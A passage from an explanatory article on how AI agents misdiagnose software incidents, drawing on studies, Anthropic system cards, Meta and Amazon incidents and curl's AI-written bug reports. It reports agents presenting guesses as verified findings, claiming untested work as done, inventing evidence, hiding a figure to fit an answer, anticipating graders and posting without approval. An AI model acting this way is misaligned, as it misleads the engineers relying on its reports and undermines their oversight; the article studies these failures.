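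Palcuie presents the New Year's Eve case as an example of gathering evidence, but Claude also interpreted the evidence correctly. The difference between this case and the cache one may be how Claude worked. On New Year's Eve it ran a new query after each finding, and the results could have proved it wrong. In the cache case, Palcuie describes asking it to explain a graph. In an interview for the QCon London conference (2026), he said that the model sometimes finds the issue faster than an engineer can and sometimes feels like "an overconfident junior".

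### Connections and timing

An agent can make a correlation look more convincing by adding a mechanism. In one of Riddell and colleagues' examples, a model claims that heavy disk activity on a machine slowed a shipping service because the service runs on that machine. The service actually runs on a different machine, which the model could have checked on the available map of the system.

Timing can rule out some explanations. In another example, a model claimed that a data store's backup had caused memory problems, even though the problems started at 12:15 and the backup began at 12:20.

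Gopal and Krishnan's agent had a rule to prefer the anomaly that started first, and the rule did harm. In one incident, a shipping service was reading a huge amount of data from disk. The agent listed the service as a candidate, then ruled it out because its trouble had started later than the checkout service's. The agent had noted "very large" disk reads for the shipping service but not the figure, 2,410 megabytes, which was about 155 times the checkout service's.

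When Gopal and Krishnan deleted the rule and changed nothing else, the number of fully correct answers rose from 11 to 19 out of 78. The earliest anomaly in a recording can easily belong to a different problem, and they suspect that the first minutes of the 30-minute recordings often contain the after-effects of an earlier fault. They haven't tested that explanation, and they ran the comparison only once.

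### Inventing a cause

When an agent runs out of evidence, it may make some up. It can invent an observation, such as an alert about a database's disk. It can also invent a result, as in a case Riddell and colleagues describe, where a model states that it cannot use its tools, assumes that a log would show a refused connection, and then treats the refused connection as a fact in its final answer.

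Small models were especially likely to skip the checks that would have given them real results. When the four-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 could investigate step by step, it used the tools to explore the system in only 23.4% of runs. In the rest, it had to guess how a fault might have spread.

An agent is more likely to invent a cause when it has little information. Tran and colleagues, whose models saw only a short summary of each incident, attribute most of the errors to invention and faulty reasoning when details were missing. Engineers often explain an incident in the form "A happened because of B", where A is the symptom and B is the cause. The models usually got A right, because it was in the summary, and then supplied a plausible B.

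But a capable model with plenty of data can also invent causes. Lu and colleagues gave ThinkDepth.ai a fixed set of states to choose from, each a kind of trouble a service can be in. In 41 of its 50 wrong diagnoses with Claude Sonnet 4.6, it made up a state outside the set, which nobody could check against the data.

### Intervening during the investigation

Kim and colleagues tried warning Claude Sonnet 4 about its bad habits, but its diagnoses of 70 bank failures did not meaningfully improve. One version of the instructions required a hypothesis for each kind of measurement, and another described the common pitfalls. The agent mentioned the warnings in its reasoning but then made the same mistakes. It looked at more kinds of data but misread them about as often as before.

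Lu and colleagues built DiagGuard, a prototype that wraps around an existing agent and intervenes at particular points without access to the answer.

1. Before the investigation begins, it gives the agent a self-audit based on the errors that agents commonly make, such as evidence they skip or misread.
2. Before the first query, it gives the agent a profile of the data that are actually there, so that the agent doesn't overlook a whole area or search for things that don't exist.
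3. When the agent drafts its answer, DiagGuard makes it reconcile the answer with the evidence it has already gathered.

In the disk fault incident, the agent with DiagGuard moved on from the noisy advertising service to the storage machines and found the right one.

Lu and colleagues tested DiagGuard on two new sets of incidents, with six agents and two models in 14 combinations. Accuracy rose in all 14, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. The smallest and largest gains both come from a set of only 57 incidents, where 3.5 points is two more correct answers. The largest gain was for mABC, the weakest of the hand-built agents that Bi and colleagues tested, which rose from two correct answers to 22.

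Lu and colleagues got a steadier figure from a test on 400 incidents, which they repeated five times. ThinkDepth.ai's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 52.5%, though it still got nearly half of the incidents wrong. The cost per incident rose from 9 to 16 cents. The data profile alone added 4.5 points and the two checks alone added 4.1, so each part seems to contribute separately.

DiagGuard mainly helped agents gather evidence. On the 57 incidents, agents gave up on a data source after a failed query in 4.7% of runs, down from 15.1%. They also less often claimed, without testing the connection, that a fault had passed between two services, though they still did so in 44.7% of runs. Agents were confused about what the data meant in 11.8% of runs before DiagGuard and 13.6% after, a difference that could be chance. As in Kim and colleagues' experiment, agents were easier to direct to the right data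 than to help interpret it.

### What stronger models still get wrong

On the same 500 incidents, the same agent made 50 wrong diagnoses with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 104 with Qwen 3.5-Plus. Lu and colleagues report each type of error as a percentage of a model's wrong diagnoses. The table converts these percentages to numbers of diagnoses, which makes it easier to see which errors the stronger model made less often.

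| Error | Qwen 3.5-Plus (104 wrong) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (50 wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence never gathered** | | |
| No comparison with a healthy period | 54 | 13 |
| Claimed link between two services not tested | 71 | 27 |
| Resources of a specific component not checked | 66 | 17 |
| No check whether other services show the same signal | 26 | 1 |
| No look at individual parts of a service | 17 | 9 |
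| No check that the cause came before the symptom | 9 | 2 |
| **Evidence misread** | | |
| Silence or missing data taken for health | 46 | 15 |
| Loudest anomaly taken for the cause | 34 | 21 |
| Meaning of the data misunderstood | 64 | 43 |
| **Reasoning not based on evidence** | | |
| Early guess kept despite later evidence | 36 | 14 |
| State invented outside the permitted set | 21 | 41 |
| Data source dropped after an error or empty result | 13 | 0 |

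Sonnet improved on Qwen most in gathering evidence and less in interpreting it. Sonnet checked the resources of a named component in 82.8% of all its investigations, compared with 16.6% for Qwen. Misunderstood data played a part in 86% of Sonnet's wrong diagnoses and 62% of Qwen's, though Sonnet had fewer such diagnoses in total. Invented states were the only error that increased in number. A wrong diagnosis from the stronger model is therefore less likely to come from skipping an obvious check and more likely to come from misunderstanding the right data.

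These figures come from one agent and two models, both of which have newer successors. They also leave out errors in investigations that ended with the right answer. But the older models that Kim and colleagues tested show a similar pattern. Faulty code appeared in 65.5% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4 but only 1.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate of the five. Misread data appeared in 79.5% of Claude's runs and 66.9% of Gemini's. Stronger models also repeat fewer tool calls. In Wang and colleagues' tests on the shop, 45% of the smallest model's calls repeated an earlier one, while GPT-5 hardly ever repeated a call.

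Kim and colleagues blame the agent's design for the errors that all five models made, because all five were run with that design. But models can also share a weakness, and an experiment with one agent can't show which of these caused the errors. Lu and colleagues' comparison suggests that both the agent and the model matter. With Qwen as the model, accuracy ranged from 42.6% to 79.6% depending on the agent. Switching ThinkDepth.ai from Qwen to Sonnet raised its accuracy from 79.2% to 90.0%. On the set of 57 incidents, the mix of errors depended more on the agent than on the model, so a company that changes only the model may see fewer mistakes, but they may be of much the same kinds.

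The stronger model was barely better at explaining how a fault had spread. Lu and colleagues compared the links between services that the agent described with the real ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. When the agent had named the right service, its explanations averaged 0.66 with Qwen and 0.67 with Sonnet. An engineer who follows the agent's account from one service to the next may therefore find wrong or missing steps, even when the agent has the cause right.

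## How a guess comes to be reported as a finding

An agent can make a reasonable guess and still wrongly report it as a finding. In the checkout example, the busy processors were a fair reason to suspect a shortage of servers. But the agent wrote "the servers lack capacity" as if it had checked, so the engineer had no sign that this still needed checking.

Reporting a guess as a finding is a separate error from naming the wrong cause. The report can mislead even if the guess is right, as when the agent in Wang and colleagues' tests correctly blamed a delay on code it had never opened. An agent that checks what it can and says what it checked may still name the wrong cause, but it hasn't misled anyone about its evidence.

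### What Anthropic found in 886 uses of one model

Companies that release AI models often publish a system card, a document about how they tested the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are one model with two sets of safeguards. To prepare it, Anthropic reviewed 886 day-to-day uses of a nearly final version inside the company, looking for work that fell short of what a competent researcher or engineer would do.

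Claude did the first reading and flagged problems that were unambiguous and looked fixable, or that a competent employee wouldn't have caused. Anthropic then grouped the problems and published one example from each of five groups, choosing examples partly for their severity and partly because they were easy to follow.

| Problem | Uses out of 886 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stated an unverified guess as fact | 41 | 4.6% |
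| Reported work as done or verified when it wasn't | 16 | 1.8% |
| Worked around a block instead of stopping | 9 | 1.0% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction or required step | 4 | 0.5% |
| Invented key details it had never observed | 3 | 0.3% |

The 4.6% figure is the share of uses with bad reporting, not the share of problems that Claude misdiagnoses. The 41 cases could include a guess that happened to be right, and would exclude a wrong diagnosis made after careful checks. The 886 uses also include jobs such as redesigning a website and merging code, and only some involve looking for a cause. Each use counts once, however long it was, and one of the published examples ran to more than 480 turns, which could contain many claims.

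The count also depends on what Claude could recognise from the records. In three of the five published examples, the user challenged a claim or ran the work and saw it fail. A guess that nobody challenged leaves less evidence, so the true number may be higher, though it could be lower if Claude flagged claims that had good support.

The 16 cases of work wrongly reported as done closely resemble the 41. In the published example, Claude rebuilt a program that produces a revenue report and said it had verified the result "end-to-end". It had checked the program's structure, permissions and data types but had not run it. The user ran it immediately and got an error.

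### A release reported as healthy

Anthropic illustrated the largest group with a case in which an engineer had just released a change to a live system and asked Claude to monitor it. After about six minutes, Claude reported that things looked healthy, with "No error movement at all so far". But it had searched only ten minutes of logs from one set of services for one error name, and had found none. Claude included those limits in the line of results it gave the engineer, but left them out of the sentence summing it up.

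An hour later, Claude still saw no reason to undo the change. Meanwhile about 77,000 errors had accumulated under other names.

Once it was clear that there was an incident, Claude estimated that it had affected between 37,000 and 54,000 requests. The real figure was about a million. Claude had relied on a log entry that the system writes only when a request finishes normally, but many of the affected requests hung until the sender gave up or a one-hour limit cut them off. An engineer using Claude's estimate to decide how urgently to respond would have relied on a figure about twenty times too small.

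Claude then added a third type of error to its account of the incident, based on an alert that a subagent had reported. The subagent's report put the alert about four minutes before the change, so the change couldn't have caused it, but Claude passed the claim on without noticing. The engineer thought it was a strange error for this incident and asked whether Claude was sure. Claude compared the times and withdrew the claim. By Claude's count, this was the third time in the review that the engineer's doubts had exposed a real mistake.

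Claude could have checked each of these claims quickly. It could have listed every error that had become more frequent since the release, instead of counting one it had chosen in advance, and it already had the time of the alert.

### A security flaw nobody had tested for

The credential-vault case belongs to the smallest group, invented details. A credential vault stores the passwords and access tokens that programs use to log in to other services. Claude was helping a user look for bugs in a new vault feature and write up the findings.

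Claude wondered what would happen if two vaults held credentials with the same name. It created a test session to find out but never used it. It still wrote in the report that the choice between the two credentials was "indeterminate", and that one customer's requests could end up using another customer's credentials.

"Indeterminate" is a claim about how the system behaves. A reader would take it to mean that someone had run the test several times and got different credentials back. Claude could properly have written only "untested". When the user asked whether there was any proof of a collision, Claude checked the session and found no events.

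The collision may still have been real, since the empty session doesn't show that the feature was safe. But a security team that believed the report might have delayed or redesigned the feature to fix a fault nobody had observed, when they could have found out whether they needed to by running the test.

### Two explanations and a test

In April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview described a case in which the model changed its answer without any new evidence. A user was simplifying a program that sends messages to Claude through Anthropic's API, its interface for other programs. Whenever the program added a user message, it also added a dummy reply, "Acknowledged." The user asked whether the dummy reply was necessary, which it would be if the API rejected two user messages in a row.

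Claude first answered that the API accepted two user messages in a row. It said the dummy message was there to keep a cache working efficiently, and gave technical details. In its next answer, it dropped that explanation and stated that the API required strict alternation and would otherwise return an error. It based this on an out-of-date sentence of documentation that it recalled from memory. When the user asked Claude to test the claim, it sent two user messages in a row, and the API accepted them.

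Claude then said it had been "wrong on all counts", but its first answer about the API had been right, and only the reason it gave for the dummy was unfounded. The correction had replaced a right answer with a wrong one. A retraction is therefore no more reliable than the original claim unless the agent has checked something in between.

A general request for a check may not be enough. In another session from the same card, a user had Mythos Preview write a technical tutorial and twice asked it to check the facts. The second request, for a "triple-check", turned up four more errors, including a function that Claude had made up. Later in the session, Claude mistook a training run's target for its progress so far and reported that the run had finished. The user had to point out that it didn't look complete.

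Anthropic wrote that several full-time employees had been working on problems like these for months, and that it didn't expect more feedback or better instructions to solve them in general. The company took these examples from internal complaints, so they don't show how common the problems are.

### Later Claude models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, shows that the problem persisted. Researchers used AI-written summaries to review about 1.5 million episodes from the final phase of the model's training. Various Claude models read about 400 of these episodes in full, and a person examined the notable claims. The clearest worrying pattern was that Opus 5 gave confident final answers that its own reasoning didn't support.

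In one episode, Claude had to solve a puzzle about folding a flat pattern into a cube. In the private reasoning it wrote before answering, it noted that B was the typical answer to such puzzles and chose B. It then explained to the user how the lines on the faces had to meet and why only one option fitted, though it had never done that analysis. A user who saw only the answer could not have known that Claude had guessed. Most of the cases Anthropic found involved mathematics.

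Very occasionally, Claude also left out evidence that would have exposed the guess. On one multiple-choice accounting question, it calculated an answer of 3,300, which was not among the options, so it picked one of about 3,600. It then left out one of the totals, because a reader who subtracted it would have got 3,300. Anthropic found answers this misleading in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. In the checkout example, an agent would be doing the same thing if it knew customer numbers were flat and left them out to make its diagnosis look consistent.

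Opus 5 did very well on Anthropic's tests of careful work. It noticed a planted flaw in every test dataset, and it nearly always read the documentation before running an unfamiliar command. In simulated faults where a hasty investigation would lead an agent to take a healthy machine out of service, it reached the right conclusion every time.

Anthropic staff and outside users who tried the model before release had a different impression. They complained that it made overconfident claims, sometimes based on invented data, and later withdrew them. Anthropic also asked Mythos 5 to check a draft of the card against the company's internal records. Mythos 5 wrote that the draft understated Anthropic's measurements of confident claims that Opus 5 later retracted. Anthropic called the review "broadly reasonable", revised the draft and said it planned new ways to measure overconfidence.

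Both results can be right. In the tests, researchers had put one trap in a known place, whereas a working session contains hundreds of small claims, any of which could be the guess that matters. Anthropic also points out that the correct action in the simulated faults was always to leave the machine alone, so a model that is merely hesitant to act will score well too.

In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 still often stated guesses as facts when they were easy to check, exaggerated how complete its work was and failed to verify important claims. Anthropic called these weaknesses more modest than those of some earlier models, but gave no counts to compare with the 41 in 886. In simulated scenarios, the model was less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim that it had finished a task.

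The biology tests for the same card suggest that some of the remaining errors are harder to catch. Mythos 5.1 almost never invented a citation, but it sometimes misrepresented what a real paper had found. Anyone can expose an invented citation by searching for the title, but only someone who knows the subject or reads the paper will notice that a real one doesn't support the claim.

Anthropic released the next version on November 9. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) says that testers found the new models clearer than earlier Fable and Mythos models. But clear writing doesn't imply good calibration, and it makes a guess easier to believe. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card, which described the model as "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" in an exercise with teams of scientists. For example, the model overestimated how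 new a small variation on existing work was.

All of this evidence comes from Anthropic's reviews of its own models. Anthropic is unusually willing to publish its models' embarrassing mistakes, and these cases give no reason to think that Claude reports guesses as findings more or less often than models from OpenAI or Google.

### Scoring that rewards a guess

One proposed explanation is the way developers score models in training and on benchmarks. Under a rule like Bi and colleagues', an agent earns a point only for naming the right cause. If it has narrowed an outage down to three equally likely causes, it will average a third of a point by naming one and get nothing by admitting that it doesn't know. Guessing therefore never scores lower than abstaining, however unlikely the guess is to be right.

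A penalty for wrong answers can make abstaining score better than guessing. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *c* points, and abstaining earns 0. If the agent has a probability *p* of being right, a guess earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) points on average, which is more than zero only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of 1 point, the agent should name a cause only if it is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of 3, it should be more than 75% sure. The agent with three equally likely causes has only a one-in-three chance of being right, so it should abstain in both cases.

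Training makes a model more likely to do whatever earned a high score. If a grader looks only at the final answer to the cube puzzle, a lucky "B" gets full marks whether or not the model says it guessed, so training doesn't reward admitting the guess. If the grader also reads the explanation, a convincing one may raise the score.

The arithmetic is sound, but it shows only what such a score would encourage. The evidence that this incentive explains Claude's behaviour is mostly indirect. In the training episodes, Anthropic found Opus 5 using cues in a problem to guess what the problem required or its grader wanted. Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. In one case, Opus 5 was checking expense claims, noticed that its total would count the same receipt twice, and planned in its visible reasoning to add a note about this. At the same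 point, the tool produced descriptions such as "the grader likely won't care", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The final report gave the inflated total without the note.

The descriptions are one program's interpretation of another, and Anthropic selected records that already looked suspicious. Still, the record clearly shows that the note was planned and that it is missing.

Anthropic found that Mythos 5's awareness of graders increased during training. When researchers suppressed that awareness by altering the model's internal activity, the model communicated differently in coding tasks. This supports the idea that expecting a grader affects what a model writes, but it does not establish that scoring is why Claude called an untested flaw "indeterminate". Researchers could test that by training two copies of a model on the same problems, penalising only one for wrong answers, and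 comparing how often each presents a guess as a fact.

### Doubts that disappear in a summary or between agents

An agent can also drop qualifications when it shortens its findings, because phrases such as "in the last ten minutes" or "for this error name" look like details it can leave out. In the release case, "none of this error in ten minutes" became "no error movement at all". Near the end of that review, Claude blamed its habit of "compressing away" the important detail. That explanation is plausible, but a model's account of its own mistakes also needs checking.

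The same thing happened when Mythos Preview was trying to speed up a program. It ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code, and recorded a time of 7.473 microseconds as a new best. In its notes, it gave the typical time as about 7.58 microseconds and described its method as waiting for a "lucky measurement". Someone who read only the record would have wrongly believed the program had become about 1.4% faster.

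In these individual cases, qualifications disappeared, but summarising may not be the reason. A model biased towards reporting good results might have left them out of a long report too. To test this properly, researchers could have an agent write long and short reports on the same investigations, then count the qualifications in each.

When a subagent reports to a main agent, which then reports to the user, each report can leave out doubts about a claim. The main agent may also treat the subagent's inference as an observation, because it arrives in the same form as a tool's output. Mythos 5's review of the Opus 5 card mentioned internal reports and early measurements suggesting that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them. Anthropic had tested little of this and plans to study it.

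Of these causes, poor communication between agents has the most direct experimental support. Kim and colleagues reduced communication failures by passing on an agent's full output as well as a summary, but few diagnoses improved. The release case suggests one reason, since the subagent's report included the time of the alert but Claude didn't use it. Passing on the evidence helps only if the main agent reads it critically. A report format that marks which statements are inferences might make that easier.

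### How often models guess when they don't know

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a set of questions that models can answer from memory, without search or other tools, or decline to answer. The firm calculates how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, counting only the questions it didn't answer correctly.

The latest rates vary widely. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis reports 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), it reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

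Astra's guessing rate of 59% means that, of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, it gets 59% wrong and declines the rest. Its error rate across all questions is therefore lower. A model with the same guessing rate that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly gets about 18 wrong and declines the other 12. If it answers only 40 correctly, it gets about 35 wrong. The guessing rate leaves out guesses that turn out to be right, because they count as correct answers.

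A newer model can give more right answers and also more wrong ones. Anthropic ran the public part of the test on Opus 5 and found that its accuracy was 11% higher than Opus 4.8's and its rate of wrong answers 6% higher. Anthropic's score subtracts wrong answers from right ones and counts abstentions as zero. If both figures are percentage points, Opus 5 scores 5 points higher than Opus 4.8. If wrong answers counted double, it would score 1 point lower. Anthropic reports a similar change from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, which abstained less often, gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and scored nearly the same overall.

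Factual recall is only a partial guide to diagnosis. A model that can't remember a fact and has no tools can only guess or decline. An agent investigating an outage can usually check, so its best response to missing information is often another query. Many diagnostic errors also have little to do with memory, such as when Claude searched for one error name and missed 77,000 others. A model that rarely guesses at trivia could make the same mistake, because it would treat the search as a sufficient check.

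Opus 5 gave more wrong answers from memory than Opus 4.8, yet it was the first Claude model to get every case right in the simulated faults with the healthy machine. Memory matters more when an agent relies on it instead of checking, as Mythos Preview did with the outdated documentation. An engineer working with a model that often guesses should ask where a claim came from and have the agent look up anything it stated from memory.

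## What happens when people follow wrong advice in software and IT

In March 2026, journalists reported two incidents in which an employee followed wrong advice from an AI tool. At Meta, staff gained access to data they had no permission to see. At Amazon, the advice contributed to one of several outages of the shopping site and app.

### A forum answer at Meta

The Meta incident began when an employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer asked an in-house AI agent to analyse it. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), the answer should have gone only to that engineer, but the agent posted it on the forum without approval. An employee followed the inaccurate advice, and for almost two hours Meta staff could access company and user data they weren't authorised to view. Meta classed the incident as SEV1, its second-highest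 severity level, and said that nobody had mishandled user data.

Accounts differ on whether the agent itself acted. The Information, which broke the story and had seen an internal incident report, wrote that the agent set off the alert by "taking action without approval". The AI-generated summary in *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, also describes the agent as acting without approval. But Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, told The Verge that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question".

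The Information says the agent posted the answer without the engineer's approval. If that was the unapproved action, both versions can be true, because the agent overstepped by posting and a person's next action made the data visible.

Clayton also argued that a person could have given the same bad advice, and that the incident would not have happened if the engineer who followed it had known better or made other checks. He said the employee dealing with the agent knew it was a bot, citing a footer that identified it as one and the employee's own reply in the thread.

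Clayton is right that people also give their colleagues bad advice, but the engineer who consulted the agent would normally have read the answer before anyone else, and the agent bypassed that step by posting it. Nobody can know whether the engineer would have caught the mistake. The Verge adds that a person might have tested the advice before sharing it. The post was labelled as a bot's work, but that didn't prevent the incident.

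ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* says the exposure lasted over two hours. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* says there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the access. These articles describe the question only as technical and the advice only as inaccurate or flawed. The public record therefore documents wrong advice but doesn't establish that the agent misdiagnosed a problem. The employee may have asked why something was broken, in which case the agent may have misdiagnosed it, or may have asked how to change a setting.

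### An outdated wiki at Amazon

The first reports about Amazon blamed AI more broadly. Its shopping site had four severe incidents in one week, including one in which customers couldn't check out or see their account details or product prices for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts what the Financial Times found in an internal document written for a meeting about the outages. An early version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back to the third quarter, but someone deleted the phrase before the meeting.

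Amazon replied publicly that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". (Roytburg quotes the company as calling the tool an agent.) Amazon said it had since updated its internal guidance. Its statement doesn't include the incident's date or length, or what the engineer changed, so it's unclear whether this was the six-hour outage.

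Amazon also says the cause was "unrelated to AI", because its systems let an engineer's error spread further than it should have. That is a narrow definition of "cause", since the incident seems to have had at least four root causes: an outdated wiki page, a tool that treated the page as current, an engineer who trusted the tool, and systems that didn't contain the error. Fixing any of them might have prevented the outage or made it smaller.

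The word "inferred" makes this case more like the slow checkout page. The tool may have read the wiki page correctly but wrongly inferred that it still described the system. But Amazon doesn't say the engineer was trying to find the cause of a fault, so this is another case of documented wrong advice that may not have involved a mistaken diagnosis.

The Financial Times had also linked Amazon's AI coding tools to at least two outages at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. GeekWire described AWS's public rebuttal as unusually pointed. One of the outages, in December 2025, involved Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. AWS told The Stack that the outage affected only one service, Cost Explorer, and that the problem was that an engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. That dispute is about what an agent did with its access, whereas in the March incident an engineer read advice and acted on it.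 Amazon says AWS wasn't involved in the March incident.

### What wrong fixes cost programmers

Researchers have run several experiments on programmers who were looking for bugs. Unlike an incident report, an experiment can show how the same engineer would have done with better advice or none.

The clearest comparison comes from *Program Repair* (2022), which predates today's models. Programmers received patches (proposed changes to the code) from automatic repair tools and had to judge whether each one was correct. When the patch was correct, they judged correctly in 21 of 23 cases and took 7.3 minutes on average. When it was incorrect, they took longer, 10.3 minutes on average, but judged correctly in only 5 of 21 cases. If every answer was a simple yes or no, they accepted 91% of the correct patches and 76% of the incorrect ones, so their verdict depended very little on whether the patch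 was correct.

Wrong patches can sometimes help programmers debug. *Interactive Patch Filtering as Debugging Aid* (2020) compared programmers who had patches with programmers who had none on four tasks, two of which came with only wrong patches. On the task with 8 wrong patches, programmers who saw them did better than those who had none, but on the task with 24, they did worse. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the number of patches may not explain the whole difference. Some of the wrong patches changed the right part of the code, which showed programmers where to look. An agent that names the right component but the wrong fault may help an engineer in the same way.

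In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?*, Huang, Mustafin and colleagues (2025) randomly divided volunteers into two groups and gave them up to two hours to fix nine faulty programs. Ten people could consult the language model GPT-4o mini, and 15 worked without AI. Both groups could run a prover, a program that checks mathematically whether code does what its specification requires and rejects wrong fixes.

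The group without AI solved more tasks correctly and submitted fewer wrong solutions. Nobody in the AI group solved the hardest task. In the screen recordings, Huang and colleagues saw what they call hallucination loops, in which the model suggested a speculative fix, the programmer tried it, the prover rejected it, and the programmer kept trying to make it work. Programmers could see from the prover's output that a fix was wrong, but they still wasted time on the next one, and after several rounds they usually didn't understand the cause.

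The model seemed to help beginners and hinder experienced programmers. But experienced programmers sent it only about 5 messages each on average, compared with 25 for beginners. Few participants copied its answers blindly. Half never pasted any of its code, and pasted code appeared in a final solution only once.

These results are weak evidence about current tools. GPT-4o mini was a small model even in 2025, and the programs were in Eiffel, a language few people use. All four volunteers who did not turn up had been assigned to the AI group, and Huang and colleagues considered the numbers too small for statistical tests. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a pilot with eight doctoral students, found little difference between repairing security flaws with and without AI. The students took 13.8 minutes on average with AI and 15.6 without, and 50% of the repaired programs worked properly with AI, compared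 with 56% without.

Newer models can still give one wrong fix after another. In focus groups with software engineering students for *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), one student described a database request that failed because a time was in the wrong format. The model kept explaining the failure and applying fixes, "and it was just wrong every time". The student switched to another model, which found the reason immediately. When the researchers asked whether participants checked the AI's information while stuck, one participant said that trying a different model was one of the first things they did because of time constraints. Switching models can work, but a second model given the same misleading evidence may make the same mistake.

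People do better when they have clear signs that the AI is wrong. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, studied 917 students on an introductory programming course. The students asked an AI assistant for code, and whenever the code worked, the teaching platform tried to replace it with a version with a small bug. The instructions warned students that the assistant was likely to make mistakes, and tests showed them when the code failed. Students were more likely to edit the code themselves after a planted bug than after a failure caused by their own prompt, and their next attempt was more likely to succeed.

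The students were repairing code and had no diagnosis to judge. But they could see a failing test, and if they made a mistake, they only had to try again. Neither Meta nor Amazon mentions a test that could have exposed the bad advice before someone applied it.

### Reports of faults that did not exist

Open-source projects publish their code for anyone to use, and outsiders report faults in it. One such project, curl, makes a program that transfers data over the internet and runs in billions of devices. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has written in detail about the AI-written reports his team receives.

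Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, examines one of the invented curl reports. It attributed a security flaw to a particular function. As evidence of a crash, it included the contents of the processor's registers and a session in a debugger (a tool for examining a running program). The function, the crash and the evidence were all made up. The agent in the credential-vault case had only described the result of a test it never ran, whereas the curl report included fake measurements.

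Such a report looks like careful work, so somebody has to check it. Stenberg describes burnout from having to say "This isn't real" many times a day. From 2019, curl paid people who found security flaws, but the team stopped at the end of January 2026 because of the flood of worthless reports. In the post announcing the end of the payments, Stenberg credited them with 87 confirmed flaws, at a cost of more than 100,000 dollars.

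The reports had improved by April, when Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that invented reports were no longer a problem. About 15 to 16% of reports now described a real security flaw, at least as high a share as in 2024, before the flood. But reports overall were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. In an informal poll, developers from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, said they saw the same trend. In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that all of the hundreds of reports from the past few months had involved AI to some extent, and that they were typically accurate.

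Better models are a likely reason for the improvement, but the curl team stopped paying for reports at about the same time, which removed the incentive to submit guesses. It also changed the system it used to receive reports. Stenberg's figures can't separate these effects. They show that AI-written reports can go from mostly worthless one year to mostly accurate the next, so the reports from 2025 are a poor guide to those that maintainers receive now.

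Even in 2025, the results depended on who was using the AI. Stenberg wrote in his weekly report of October 17, 2025 that his team had worked through 809 possible issues from two AI tools, ZeroPath and Aisle. About 15% of them, or roughly 120, were real problems, which the team fixed, but people also had to read nearly 700 other reports that led to no fix.

### Forty-five reports in one morning

On November 5, 2026, the curl project received 45 reports of security flaws at once from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service that uses AI to examine open-source code. The project had asked to take part. The scanner rated one flaw as medium severity and 44 as low. Stenberg (2026) published the team's first verdict on all 45 in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

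| Verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaw | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

In the report that was completely wrong, the AI claimed that curl's correct method was a flaw and recommended a worse one that would have created the flaw it warned about. Unlike the Meta and Amazon incidents, this is a documented misdiagnosis with a harmful fix. It did no damage because the maintainers knew the code well enough to reject the fix. Someone less familiar with the code might have applied the patch and believed it made curl safer.

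The scanner had found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases, so most of its mistakes were in judging what kind of problem it was. Some of the disagreement arises because the curl team has recently been tightening its standard for what counts as a low-severity flaw. But 80% of the flaws the scanner reported turned out to be ordinary bugs, far above the 2026 average of about 43%.

Even accurate reports each take hours to days to assess, and Stenberg says in his slides that the better ones take longer. Once the team has confirmed a problem, fixing it is usually quick. Some of the patches that came with the 45 reports were almost exactly right, but more often someone had to study a long report and write the fix. Two weeks later, eleven of the problems were still unresolved.

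In his weekly report of October 24, 2026, Stenberg says that about ten new reports a day arrived over the previous weekend and the days after it. He also complains about people who propose changes to curl and paste in long AI-written explanations. He suspects that some of them don't understand the changes their agents produced. If so, the maintainers are the first people to check the agent's reasoning. The team now allows each contributor only two open proposals at a time.

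Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) announced a larger change. Since October 26, people have had to report low- and medium-severity curl flaws publicly instead of privately. This lets outsiders help assess them. It may also expose a real flaw before it is fixed, but Stenberg wrote that the key maintainers were overloaded and the project had to act "to survive".

### Wrong teams and dismissed alerts

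OSS Scanner's main error was overstating how serious problems were. Agents that sort support tickets and security alerts can also send a problem to the wrong people or dismiss it.

In the checkout example, an agent that blames a lack of capacity might send the ticket to the team that manages the servers. That team could lose an hour adding machines before someone suspects the cache and passes the ticket on, possibly with the wrong explanation still attached. But the people who receive a misrouted ticket at least have a chance of noticing the mistake, because they can see that the problem isn't theirs. People misroute problems too. Without Claude, Palcuie would have done so with the New Year's Eve fraud.

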